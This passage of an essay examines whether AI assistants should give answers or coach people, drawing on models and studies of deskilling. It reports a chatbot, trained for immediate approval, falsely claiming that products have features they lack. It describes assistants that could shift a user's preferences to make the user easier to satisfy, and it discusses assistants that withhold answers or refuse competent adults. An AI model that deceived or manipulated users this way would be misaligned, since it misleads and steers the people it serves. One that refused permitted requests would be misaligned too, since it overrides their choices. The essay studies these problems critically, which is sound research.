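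Rights can help people who can't easily leave. Taylor discusses Nien-hê Hsieh's proposal to let workers contest decisions inside a company, which would give them some protection without quitting. Taylor would use such measures only where competition fails, because a government or union strong enough to enforce them could itself dominate people. Hamilton puts more emphasis on ways for people to hold AI companies to account, but notes that these companies are hard to regulate because they change quickly and operate across borders. For AI assistants, useful rights might include notice before a price rise, the right to take one's data to another provider, and continued access during a dispute.

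Owning the assistant could protect people more completely. If the perfect assistant ran on the worker's own computer and nobody else could change it or switch it off, the worker would not depend on a provider, even with an unaided score of zero.

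## Putting unaided skill into an AI assistant's objective

When someone asks for help, an AI assistant can give the answer or help the person work it out. Its choice depends on its objective, the measure of success it tries to maximize. Adding a reward for unaided skill to that objective, as a developer worried about deskilling might, is often unnecessary and can make the assistant's choices worse.

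### Skill as part of the situation

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the assistance game formally. At each step the game is in some state s, which describes the situation. The human takes an action aᴴ, the assistant takes an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here θ is the goal, which only the human knows at the start. A transition rule gives the chance of each possible next state. The assistant tries to maximize the expected value of

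R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft. The state consists of the blocks, the players' positions and what the players are carrying. Each correct change to the house earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. The assistant had to work out which house the person had in mind. People needed fewer actions to build the house with its help than alone.

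That state doesn't record how well the player can build alone. If a player forgot how to make a roof because the assistant always made it, the state would look the same, so the assistant could not take the loss into account. This hardly matters in a short game, but it would matter for an assistant that people use for years.

A developer can account for changes in the person's unaided skill by adding that skill to the state and having the transition rule describe how each kind of help changes it. The reward can stay the same. Skill then affects the assistant's choice whenever it affects later rewards.

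### When to answer and when to coach

Suppose an assistant can answer a question outright or coach the person through it.

| | Success on this task | Success on later tasks done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Coach | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Suppose also that the effect on skill lasts, that later tasks done with the AI go equally well whether or not it coaches now, and that the person must do 2% of later tasks without it. Coaching loses 0.3 now and gains 0.3 on each later task done alone, so it is better overall only if the person can expect to do more than one later task alone. At 2%, that means more than 50 later tasks in total.

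The table shows how much better or worse coaching is than answering for other numbers of tasks and other levels of availability.

| Later tasks | AI available for 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| 50 | +1.2 | 0 | −0.29 |
| 200 | +5.7 | +0.9 | −0.24 |
| 1,000 | +29.7 | +5.7 | 0 |

If the assistant is available 99.9% of the time, someone who does one such task every working day would need about four years to break even on one coaching session.

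The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the benefit of coaching fades by 2% with each later task, its total never exceeds 49 tasks' worth, so at 98% availability coaching never quite becomes worthwhile. If the benefit does not fade, and the extra skill also helps the person catch the AI's mistakes and raises success with the AI by 0.01, the average gain per later task rises from 0.006 to about 0.016. Coaching then becomes worthwhile after 19 tasks instead of 50. An effect on assisted work that is too small for most experiments to detect could therefore matter more than the benefit of coaching during outages.

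An assistant also doesn't have to coach every time. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker whose skill is either low or high and who meets three kinds of task. Training tasks build skill, repeat tasks build little, and only a skilled human can do novel tasks. The worker does each task by hand or gives it to the AI. On a novel task, a skilled worker earns 100 points by hand, and every other combination earns at most 1.

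On training and repeat tasks, the AI always earns 5 points more than working by hand. Working by hand is worth it only if it makes the worker sufficiently more likely to be skilled next time. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Yang and colleagues use, their numbers imply these thresholds:

| Worker and task | Increase in the chance of being skilled next time, if done by hand | How much being skilled must be worth to justify it |
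|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, training task | 30 percentage points | 19 points |
| Unskilled, repeat task | 5 percentage points | 111 points |
| Skilled, training task | 4 percentage points | 139 points |

Yang and colleagues used illustrative numbers, not measured ones, to compute the best long-run plan. In it, the unskilled worker did training tasks by hand and gave repeat tasks to the AI. When they raised the reward for novel tasks from 100 to 1,000, the worker did more by hand. They didn't reward skill itself, so the plan protects skill only because skilled workers earn more later. It would protect much less if the AI could do novel tasks too.

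### Counting the same loss twice

An assistant that counts all future rewards correctly already includes the instrumental value of skill. In the example, suppose 30 later tasks lie ahead and the AI will be available for 98% of them. Coaching would raise later rewards by 0.18 but lower the current reward by 0.3, so the assistant should answer. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.18 for the skill, the assistant counts the later gain as 0.36 and coaches, which leaves the person 0.12 worse off than answering would. Doubling the value of skill this way causes the wrong choice whenever between 25 and 50 tasks lie ahead.

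*When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) shows that an assistant can learn to withhold advice without any such bonus. The paper simulates a user who pays less attention to advice after getting advice they didn't need, as drivers do when a car warns them about their own garage. The assistant was rewarded only for the user's correct decisions. In one simulation, the user made 91% of decisions correctly when the assistant chose when to speak, compared with 85% when it always gave advice and 77% when it never did. It stayed silent on familiar tasks because needless advice would have made the user ignore it later. The same reasoning applies to skill, although the simulation models only attention and nobody has tested it on real users.

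A bonus for unaided skill can be right when the assistant's objective covers too short a period. If the objective covers only the current conversation, it leaves out later tasks, so the assistant will always answer rather than coach. A developer can correct this with a bonus equal to the rise in unaided success multiplied by the number of later tasks the person should expect to do alone. With 200 later tasks and an assistant that is available 98% of the time, the person should expect to do 4 alone. If coaching raises unaided success by 0.3, the bonus for coaching is 4 × 0.3, or 1.2. Singh and colleagues do something similar in their two-period model, which gives a separate value to the skill a worker has left when the second period ends.

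Discounting can shorten the horizon too. A discount factor of 0.9 per task makes all future tasks together worth only nine present ones, so at 98% availability the assistant would never coach. It would coach only if the factor were above about 0.98.

The right time horizon may also depend on whom the assistant serves. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses a model by Caosun and Aral in which skill grows with practice and shrinks as people hand over more work. The paper applies a yearly discount rate of 33% for a manager judged on three years' results and 10% for the worker. At those rates, a lasting gain of one unit a year is worth about three units to the manager and ten to the worker. An assistant that served the manager would therefore coach the worker less.

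Another reason for a bonus is that forecasts can go wrong when people change how much they rely on AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who hand over more tasks when the AI does better than they do, and who lose skill as they practise less. Take a learner with a skill of 0.4 out of 1, who gives 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. With the paper's illustrative settings, an assistant that assumed this share would stay constant would predict that the learner's skill would rise and settle at about 0.54. But in the model, the learner hands over more and more tasks because the AI is better at first, and their skill eventually falls towards zero.

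People probably don't lose all their skill, contrary to this model's assumption, but the feedback between reliance and skill is plausible. An assistant that always gives answers never sees the person work alone, so it has little evidence about their skill. A bonus for unaided skill is a crude way to correct a bad forecast, because nobody can choose the right size for the bonus without knowing how wrong the forecast is. Asking the person to try an occasional task alone would improve the forecast.

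If unaided skill is valuable for its own sake, rewarding it doesn't count anything twice, because that value isn't part of success on later tasks. In an assistance game, the value of the skill belongs in the reward that the human and the assistant share. The assistant would then have to learn how much the person cares about the skill, just as it has to learn which house they want to build.

### Proximal State Nudging

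Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, put a bonus for learning into an assistant that shares control of a car. The driver and the AI both steer, and the car follows a weighted mix of their inputs. The name refers to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. The method works as follows:

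1. Learners drive with and without help. For each situation on the road, the system estimates the average reward they go on to earn with help and subtracts the average they earn without it. It rescales the difference to lie between 0 and 1 and treats it as the situation's learnability.
2. During practice, the system generates several routes the car could take next and gives each a score of w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward.
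3. It steers the driver towards the route with the highest score.
4. It gives less help where learnability is high, so that drivers can see the effects of their own actions.

A learner on a racetrack might already take a bend well from the ideal line but struggle after drifting wide. The system would then nudge the car wide so that the learner could practise recovering.

Learnability in this sense measures how much help improves the result, which is not quite the same as how much a person would learn. Srivastava and colleagues expect low scores for situations that are far too hard, because the learner will fail with or without help. That is reasonable when help is weak, as in their tests on simulated learners, where the AI had 10% of the control. But in the driving studies, the AI supplied 80% of the steering when it helped. An AI that strong could get a beginner through a situation too hard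 to learn from, and that situation would then score high.

The researchers set both weights to 0.5 by hand. Equal weights don't make learning and performance equally important, because the two are measured in different units. In the parking study, the task reward was the same for every option, so the weights made no difference and the system chose the most learnable starting position. In the answer-or-coach example, the weight on skill depends on how many tasks the person will later do alone, a number this method does not estimate.

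Sixty people, mostly university students, took part in two studies on a driving simulator, 30 in each. Each person drove alone, practised, then drove alone again. Some practised with Proximal State Nudging, some with plain blending (shared steering that ignores learning) and some by themselves.

| | Racing | Parallel parking |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in unaided skill, compared with plain blending | About five times the improvement in lap time | Larger, but statistically clear mainly from an unfamiliar starting angle, where it was over seven times as large |
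| Gain in unaided skill, compared with practising alone | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but less improvement in lap time | Larger, again mainly from the unfamiliar angle |
| Collisions during practice | About half as many as when practising alone | Fewer than when practising alone, but more than with plain blending |

Practising alone worked best for people who only wanted a faster lap. It also caused the most collisions, which are harmless in a simulator but could be serious in a real car. The method's advantage is that people learned more than with ordinary assistance and crashed less than when practising alone. The sevenfold gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a ratio can be large when the comparison group learned very little.

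Only ten people used each method in each study, and the experiment took about an hour. Srivastava and colleagues did not test whether people kept the skill afterward. They also treated learnability as fixed for the whole session, although they updated it regularly for the simulated learners. The method needs an expert system that can already do the task, which is easier to provide for parking than for writing a good legal argument. The researchers suggest that a programming assistant could use the same idea by varying whether it supplies a word, a line or a whole function.

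### Coaching for independence

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reward the coach only for what the learner can do alone. Their "Value of Independence" is the total reward the learner could expect if coaching stopped permanently now.

One argument holds that coaching is not an assistance game, because learner and coach have different rewards. The model behind this argument assumes that the learner wants the best result now, with all the help on offer. But many learners also want to do well later. A drone pilot who hopes to race alone next month shares the coach's aim, even if they are tempted to lean on the coach's help today. An assistance game could represent such a learner if it included skill in the state and counted rewards far enough into the future.

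The Value of Independence amounts to assuming that the AI will be unavailable from now on. In the answer-or-coach example, an AI with this objective would always coach, even if only one task remained and the AI would almost certainly be available for it. That suits a pilot whose competition bans AI help, but not an office worker who will have the AI on 98% of days.

To train the coach, Wang and colleagues simulated learners who had certain probabilities of gaining or losing skill after successes and failures. They rewarded the coach for each rise in skill. The coach can't measure real people's skill directly, so it estimates their skill from how quickly they fly through each gate on the course. It gives more help to beginners than to better pilots, and adjusts its help near the gates, where mistakes matter most.

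In a study of 33 people, with 11 for each kind of coach, everyone flew two laps alone, trained for about 40 minutes, and then flew two more laps alone.

| Coach | Fall in average lap time | Fall in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| New coach | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Help that fades on a fixed schedule | 11.3% (could be chance) | 2.00 |
| As little help as needed to succeed | 6.2% (could be chance) | 1.11 (could be chance) |

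Pilots with the new coach clearly improved. It is less certain that the new coach was better than the other two, because the direct comparisons gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, above the usual threshold of 0.05. No group practised without AI, so the study can't show whether the coach beats ordinary practice. In Srivastava and colleagues' racing study, ordinary practice produced the largest improvement in lap time.

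The pilots also rated the new coach highest for satisfaction and were less likely to say that it intervened too much. Help that builds skill can therefore be popular, at least with people who came to learn.

### Helping too early and too much

Chat assistants seem to behave very differently. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models act as teachers while a weaker model worked through 1,500 math problems, programming problems and brain teasers. The teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once.

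The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved anyway. The help turned 25.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong. It did not reliably help the student with new problems that needed the same skill.

Frequent help was sometimes justified, since the student solved only 43% of the problems alone. In another version, the teachers could read all the reasoning and learn whether the final answer was right before deciding whether to help. They stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. The teachers had helped too often partly because they could not tell early on whether the student would succeed, and they helped when in doubt. Changing what an assistant values would not by itself make it better at predicting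 when a student will succeed.

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. The people stepped in less often than the models (74% of the time compared with 94%) and much later. They gave away the full solution in 5.4% of their messages, compared with 14.2% for the models. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

The finding about new problems is weak evidence about people because the student was itself a language model. It could only reread the earlier exchange, whereas a person might remember the idea and practise it. The findings about when and how the teachers helped are more direct evidence, though newer models may behave differently.

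### Increasing a person's power

An assistant that predicts which tasks a person will do later may miss unexpected ones. Some researchers avoid this by having the assistant increase the person's "empowerment", meaning their power to affect what happens, whatever they turn out to want. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this as an alternative to inferring people's goals.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure it by how much a person's present action reveals about the future. If four buttons lead to four different outcomes and the person presses each equally often, the measure is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero. The assistant tries to maximize the discounted total over time,

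E[Σ γᵗ I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s)]

where I is this measure (mutual information), aᴴ is the human's action in the present state s, and s⁺ is a later state. An assistant that moves an obstacle out of someone's way raises the total, because the person can then reach more places.

This objective does not protect unaided skill directly, because Myers and colleagues calculate the person's influence while the robot is helping. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that maximizes this influence over a long enough horizon guarantees the person some minimum average reward. The person earns that reward with the robot's help too. Like the extended mind reply, the objective counts what a person can do with the tool as what the person can do.

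The same is true of the objective in Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It combines how likely a person is to reach each of many possible goals, given how the AI will behave. Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power. Suppose a person can reach all eight this way with the AI's help. Without it, they could once reach four (2 bits) but can now reach only one (0 bits). If the AI never fails, their power stays at 3 bits, so the objective doesn't count the loss.

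Losing unaided skill affects the objective if the AI's model of the world includes outages and the person's skill. With an outage 2% of the time, losing the skill lowers average power from 2.98 to 2.94 bits. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives extra weight to times when people have little power, so it would count the loss more heavily than this average does. Because it considers many possible goals, it could also give weight to a skill that none of the person's current tasks require. Whether it protects unaided skill therefore depends largely on whether the developer included failures of the AI in the model.

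Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied a simpler version to programming. They trained an assistant to write code for as long as a language model could readily predict it, and then stop. This leaves the person to make the less predictable choices, such as how to design the program. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one that wrote longer suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of the code they had accepted.

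For an experienced programmer this seems a good division of work, because the assistant takes over the drudgery and the programmer keeps practising design. It may be a poor one for a beginner, because a loop that a language model can easily predict may be what the beginner needs to learn to write. The method bases predictability on the model's knowledge, not the user's, and considers only the effect of the next action. Ellis and colleagues had people program alone before they tried the assistants but not afterward, so the study can't show what happened to their skill.

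A developer could instead measure the person's power with the AI switched off. That would protect unaided skill, but if the objective included nothing else, it would give the assistant no credit for finishing a routine letter for someone who will never have to write one alone. The Value of Independence has the same fault.

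## Who decides how much unaided skill is worth

An assistant can estimate how often a person will have to work without it, but it is harder to find out how much that person cares about a skill for its own sake. The assistant could go by whether they approve of its help at the time, what they choose, how they judge the help once they have seen the consequences, or what they would endorse on reflection. These can lead to different conclusions about the same person and skill.

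### What chess students clicked

Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who worked on the Turkish school experiment, later ran a 12-week training programme for chess students with Stefanos Poulidis. Poulidis describes it in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Glessmer (2026) writes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 students had all trained at a chess club for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger. They received a base payment of $10 and could earn up to $150 more in bonuses.

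The students practised against a chess engine set to their own level. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's website, the app alerted every student when there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After the student moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed them the move and explained why it mattered. The researchers gave some students, chosen at random, one extra feature, a button that revealed the best move whenever they pressed it.

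Over the 12 weeks, students without the AI button improved by 64%, and students with it improved by 30%. Those with the button did better in training games at first, but they did worse when tested without AI and played 24% fewer training games. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that the gap remained weeks after the training ended. Glessmer notes that both groups still learned more than students who had not taken part.

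In the first week, students pressed the button about five times per game. By the twelfth week, they pressed it about 11 times per game, or once every three to four moves. They understood what they were losing by doing this, and one said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on".

The students' answers to the researchers suggest that an assistant would be wrong to infer from these clicks that they wanted to see more and more moves. Many said that pressing the button made training less rewarding. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, the largest group of those with the button, 40%, chose no tips at all. Glessmer thinks these students wanted to remove the temptation, but some may have found the tips unhelpful, and the other 60% chose something else.

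A click for help shows what a student wanted at that move, when help had no penalty and the benefit of struggling was weeks away. It also depends on how easy the developer makes it to click. In the second puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for help more often when the randomly assigned penalty was lower, and there is no reason to think they cared less about learning.

People may also choose help that teaches them little. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players on a chess site. They were far more likely to look at AI feedback after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on successes lowered their later performance and feedback on failures raised it.

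The chess students had joined a training programme, so they clearly wanted to improve, and their clicks conflicted with that goal. An accountant who hands more work to AI each month may have no such goal, so their choices may be a fair guide to what they want.

### Judging help after seeing the consequences

Approval at the time has a further weakness, because an AI can raise it by misleading people. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed this with a shopping chatbot. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a system learns to produce whatever people rate highly. Liang and colleagues compared this with a version in which the feedback comes after the consequences:

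1. A simulated shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see all their features.
2. The shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, such as a television that turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The shopper compares two such experiences and says which service was better.

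Ordinary training leaves out the third step.

The researchers scored a decision at 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $2,000 when a suitable television cost $1,500 would score 0.75.

When one model was trained on immediate feedback, its shoppers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their decisions averaged −0.71. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the model was trained with hindsight, satisfaction averaged 0.41, but decisions averaged 0.18.

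Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought.

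The buyer of a television learns the truth soon after opening the box, but nothing similar happens to the worker in the example, who always has the AI and still scores 85 on every job. Similarly, people in the shopping study who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not reflect a suitable product they had missed.

If the worker never has to work without AI and doesn't care about the skill for its own sake, their rating in hindsight leaves out nothing important. If they lose the AI in the third year, a rating given after two years came too early. If they do care about the skill, they need another way to notice the loss, especially since using AI makes people overestimate their own performance, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Working without AI for an afternoon every few months might be enough.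 A trainee who never learned the skill would find out much less this way, because they would find the work hard but wouldn't know how it feels to someone who has learned to do it well.

Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a short period of hindsight can miss. If people see the consequences for N steps, a comparison of two assistants can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

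where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each working day is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, which makes the whole future worth at most 100. After 30 days of hindsight, the comparison could still be wrong by up to 73. After 250 days, it could be wrong by up to 8. A skill that fades over months therefore needs a much longer period of hindsight than a television does.

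Because this method uses simulated outcomes, a developer could show people an outage they have never experienced. The simulated outages would have to be as frequent as real ones. If the AI fails on one day in 50 but the simulation shows it failing every second day, people will give the skill too much weight.

The simulation would also have to predict how much skill people lose from each kind of help. In the shopping study, a smaller model that simulated outcomes less accurately still worked fairly well, with decisions averaging 0.12 instead of 0.18. The chatbot could not exploit the errors, because they did not depend on what it told the shopper. But a simulation that leaves out skill loss always errs in favour of giving answers.

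### When the AI changes what a person cares about

People judging in hindsight may care about different things than they did before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The same problem arises when a learner asks never to be given answers, then later demands one.

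The assistant may also have caused the change. A worker might stop caring about writing well because an AI has done all their writing for a year. Carroll and colleagues model this with a reward function that changes over time, partly in response to what the AI does. They say the AI has influenced someone if their preferences would have developed differently without it. Such influence can be good, as when a tutor gets a pupil interested in history.

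A small example shows how much depends on whether the assistant serves the user's earlier or later self. Suppose a month of coaching is worth 6 to a user, whether or not they care about their unaided skill. A month of answers is worth 10 to a user who doesn't care about the skill, but only 2 to one who does. The user cares at first, but stops caring after three months of answers. The table shows what a year of assistance is worth.

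| Whose preferences count | Answers all year | Coaching all year |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | 24 | 72 |
| The user's in each month | 96 | 72 |
| The user's at the end | 120 | 72 |

An assistant that tries to satisfy the user month by month will give answers only if it looks more than six months ahead. The first three months are a loss, but answers turn the user into someone who is easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple models with one permanent change of preferences, an assistant that looks far enough ahead will cause the change if the changed person can be better satisfied on average. This complicates the case for a long horizon. An assistant needs one to count the later uses of a skill, but it also gives the assistant more to gain from a user who no longer cares about the skill.

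Serving only the first self would avoid that problem in this example but cause another, which Carroll and colleagues call "lock-in". Someone who at 25 wanted to do all their arithmetic by hand might still be coached to do so at 50, long after changing their mind for good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no assistant. Suppose working without an assistant is worth 4 a month to either self, or 48 a year. Coaching all year passes, and answering all year fails because the first self values it at only 24. But answering for up to six months and coaching for the rest would also pass. The rule excludes the plans the first self would most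 dislike, but it doesn't determine how much the skill is worth. When a person's possible selves disagree strongly, it may not let the assistant do anything.

### An expert, a student and a person with a disability

Whether a person's earlier or later self should decide may depend mostly on which has experienced life both with and without AI. A translator with thirty years' experience might once have loved finding the right word and now leave it to AI without regret. The later self has a good claim to decide because it has worked both ways. The translator's interest may have faded only from lack of use, so they should be asked again after a week of translating without AI. If they still have no regrets about leaving the work to AI, there is little reason to let the earlier self overrule them. AI may have caused the change, but a digital camera can also cause a photographer to lose interest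 in the darkroom, and few people would say the photographer has been wronged.

A twelve-year-old who wants AI to write their essays doesn't know what it is like to write well. At twenty, they will probably be glad if they learned, but they may not miss the skill if they didn't. Since they may approve of either path later, their approval doesn't show which was better. Parents and teachers have a better claim to decide how much the skill is worth, because they know what it makes possible. The child's right to an open future is another reason to err on the side of learning.

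Someone who loses their sight at forty and has an AI read to them might once have dreaded needing help and placed great value on reading unaided. Afterward, they may find that they care about the books, not how the words reach them. Their earlier fears shouldn't determine how much unaided reading is worth, because they formed those fears before they had lived that way. Withholding help would also be pointless, because no amount of practice will let them read print again.

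An assistant shouldn't assume that people with disabilities don't care about unaided skill. A blind person may want to learn braille, and someone recovering from a stroke may want to try to recall a word even when the AI could supply it at once. The assistant can't infer these preferences from the disability, so it would have to ask.

### What a person would endorse on reflection

The chess students' answers about future training are close to a reflective judgment, because the students gave them after 12 weeks of experience and not in the middle of a difficult game. Such a judgment can take account of a skill loss the person has never felt, if somebody tells them about it.

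An assistant usually has to guess what a person would say on reflection, and may end up using its developer's idea of a good life instead. People also readily endorse effort they don't have to make yet. Many would say on reflection that they want to be better at mental arithmetic or to play the piano, but some of them are right not to practise.

Following a person's sincere ambition can serve them badly. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant encouraged him to become one, he would come to hate it, and an assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing anyway. A person may likewise choose coaching in January and be miserable with it by June. Their misery is a good reason to reconsider, but one impatient request for an answer late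 at night is not. An assistant could give the answer that night and ask the next day whether the person still wants to be coached.

### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that withholds an answer for the user's own good makes a decision that adults normally make for themselves. It may misjudge the user, who may have learned the skill long ago or have a deadline in ten minutes. Many people think adults are entitled to neglect their skills, even if the assistant is right that they will lose them. This objection is strongest when the assistant flatly refuses a clear request from a competent adult.

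The objection to restricting AI help has less force when people welcome the restriction. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that guides learners in how they ask AI for help while solving problems. Scores for retained knowledge rose by 1.9 points among learners using the system, compared with 0.3 among those using an ordinary assistant. Several of the guided learners were glad to avoid "being spoonfed answers", and one said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole problem and pasted back the response. However, these people were trying to learn, and someone at work might find the same guidance irritating.

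The simplest way to avoid paternalism is to ask users how much help they want, preferably before the work begins. A chess student could decide before a game to ask an AI assistant for no more than three moves. If the assistant then refused to give a fourth, it would be enforcing the student's own decision. Even people who can no longer judge an AI's work can usually say what they want to be able to do themselves.

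Asking users whether they want coaching or just an answer also has a downside, because it interrupts them. If giving the wrong kind of help is as bad for the user as 20 interruptions, the assistant should ask only when it has more than a 5% chance of guessing wrong. It should just answer if 2% of the people using a company's accounting software want coaching, but it should ask on a homework site where 60% do. If the user's reply can guide ten tasks, asking becomes worthwhile at a 0.5% chance of guessing wrong.

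An assistant could also offer an answer mode and a coaching mode, but if switching takes one click, the switch may work much like the chess students' button. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting the number of hints in a session. A delay leaves the decision with the user but makes it harder to get help on impulse.

Restricting access to AI can also backfire. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, students with restricted access to an AI tutor sent bursts of questions as soon as they could use it, and learned less effectively than students with unrestricted access. The tutor mainly benefited students who knew less at the start and those who were better at managing their own study.

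The best arrangement may differ between students in the same class. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), 121 physics students received either AI hints or workbook answers that a system recommended. Among the top third, the ability to manage their own learning fell by 0.48 standard deviations with the hints and 0.97 with the answers. In a second experiment, students chose when to get AI help. High achievers' scores rose by 0.38 standard deviations, but low achievers' autonomy fell by about the same amount.

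A third option is to set a default according to the purpose of the task. A hospital's dosing tool should give a nurse the dose immediately, while an app for nursing students should let them work it out first. A school that turns off direct answers is using its existing authority over coursework, but an assistant has no such authority over an adult at home. Adults should be able to change the default, because what they want may differ from the task's intended purpose. For example, someone repeating a compulsory safety course for the fourth year may want only the certificate.

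In the chess study, students learned less when they asked for help with positions that were hard but within their ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference to their learning. This suggests that, instead of coaching throughout, an assistant could answer most of a learner's questions directly and hold back only when working out the answer is likely to teach them something.

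### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's written policy is closest to the standard of reflection. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, accepts people's reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. The person's intentions matter, because some people who ask for help with code may want to learn to program and others may not. Under this policy, a skill counts only as much as the person would count it, which answers much of the charge of paternalism. Claude still has to guess a person's intentions when they paste in a problem without saying why.

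On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is faithfulness to human intent, which means helping people pursue what matters to them. The update also explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what a person wants, so it could avoid asking a learner the same question every day.

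Faithfulness to a user's intent and support for the user's agency agree when the user wants to learn. When a tired programmer wants only the finished code, faithfulness to intent favours writing it, while agency might favour explaining it. But if acting for oneself includes acting with an AI, the finished code also strengthens the programmer's agency.

OpenAI's other statements suggest that a user who insists on an answer should usually get it. An earlier version of its *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as a tool for empowering users and aimed to maximize their autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites human autonomy as a reason not to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good.

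Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A student who asks for help with learning and then keeps demanding answers would be a more useful example.
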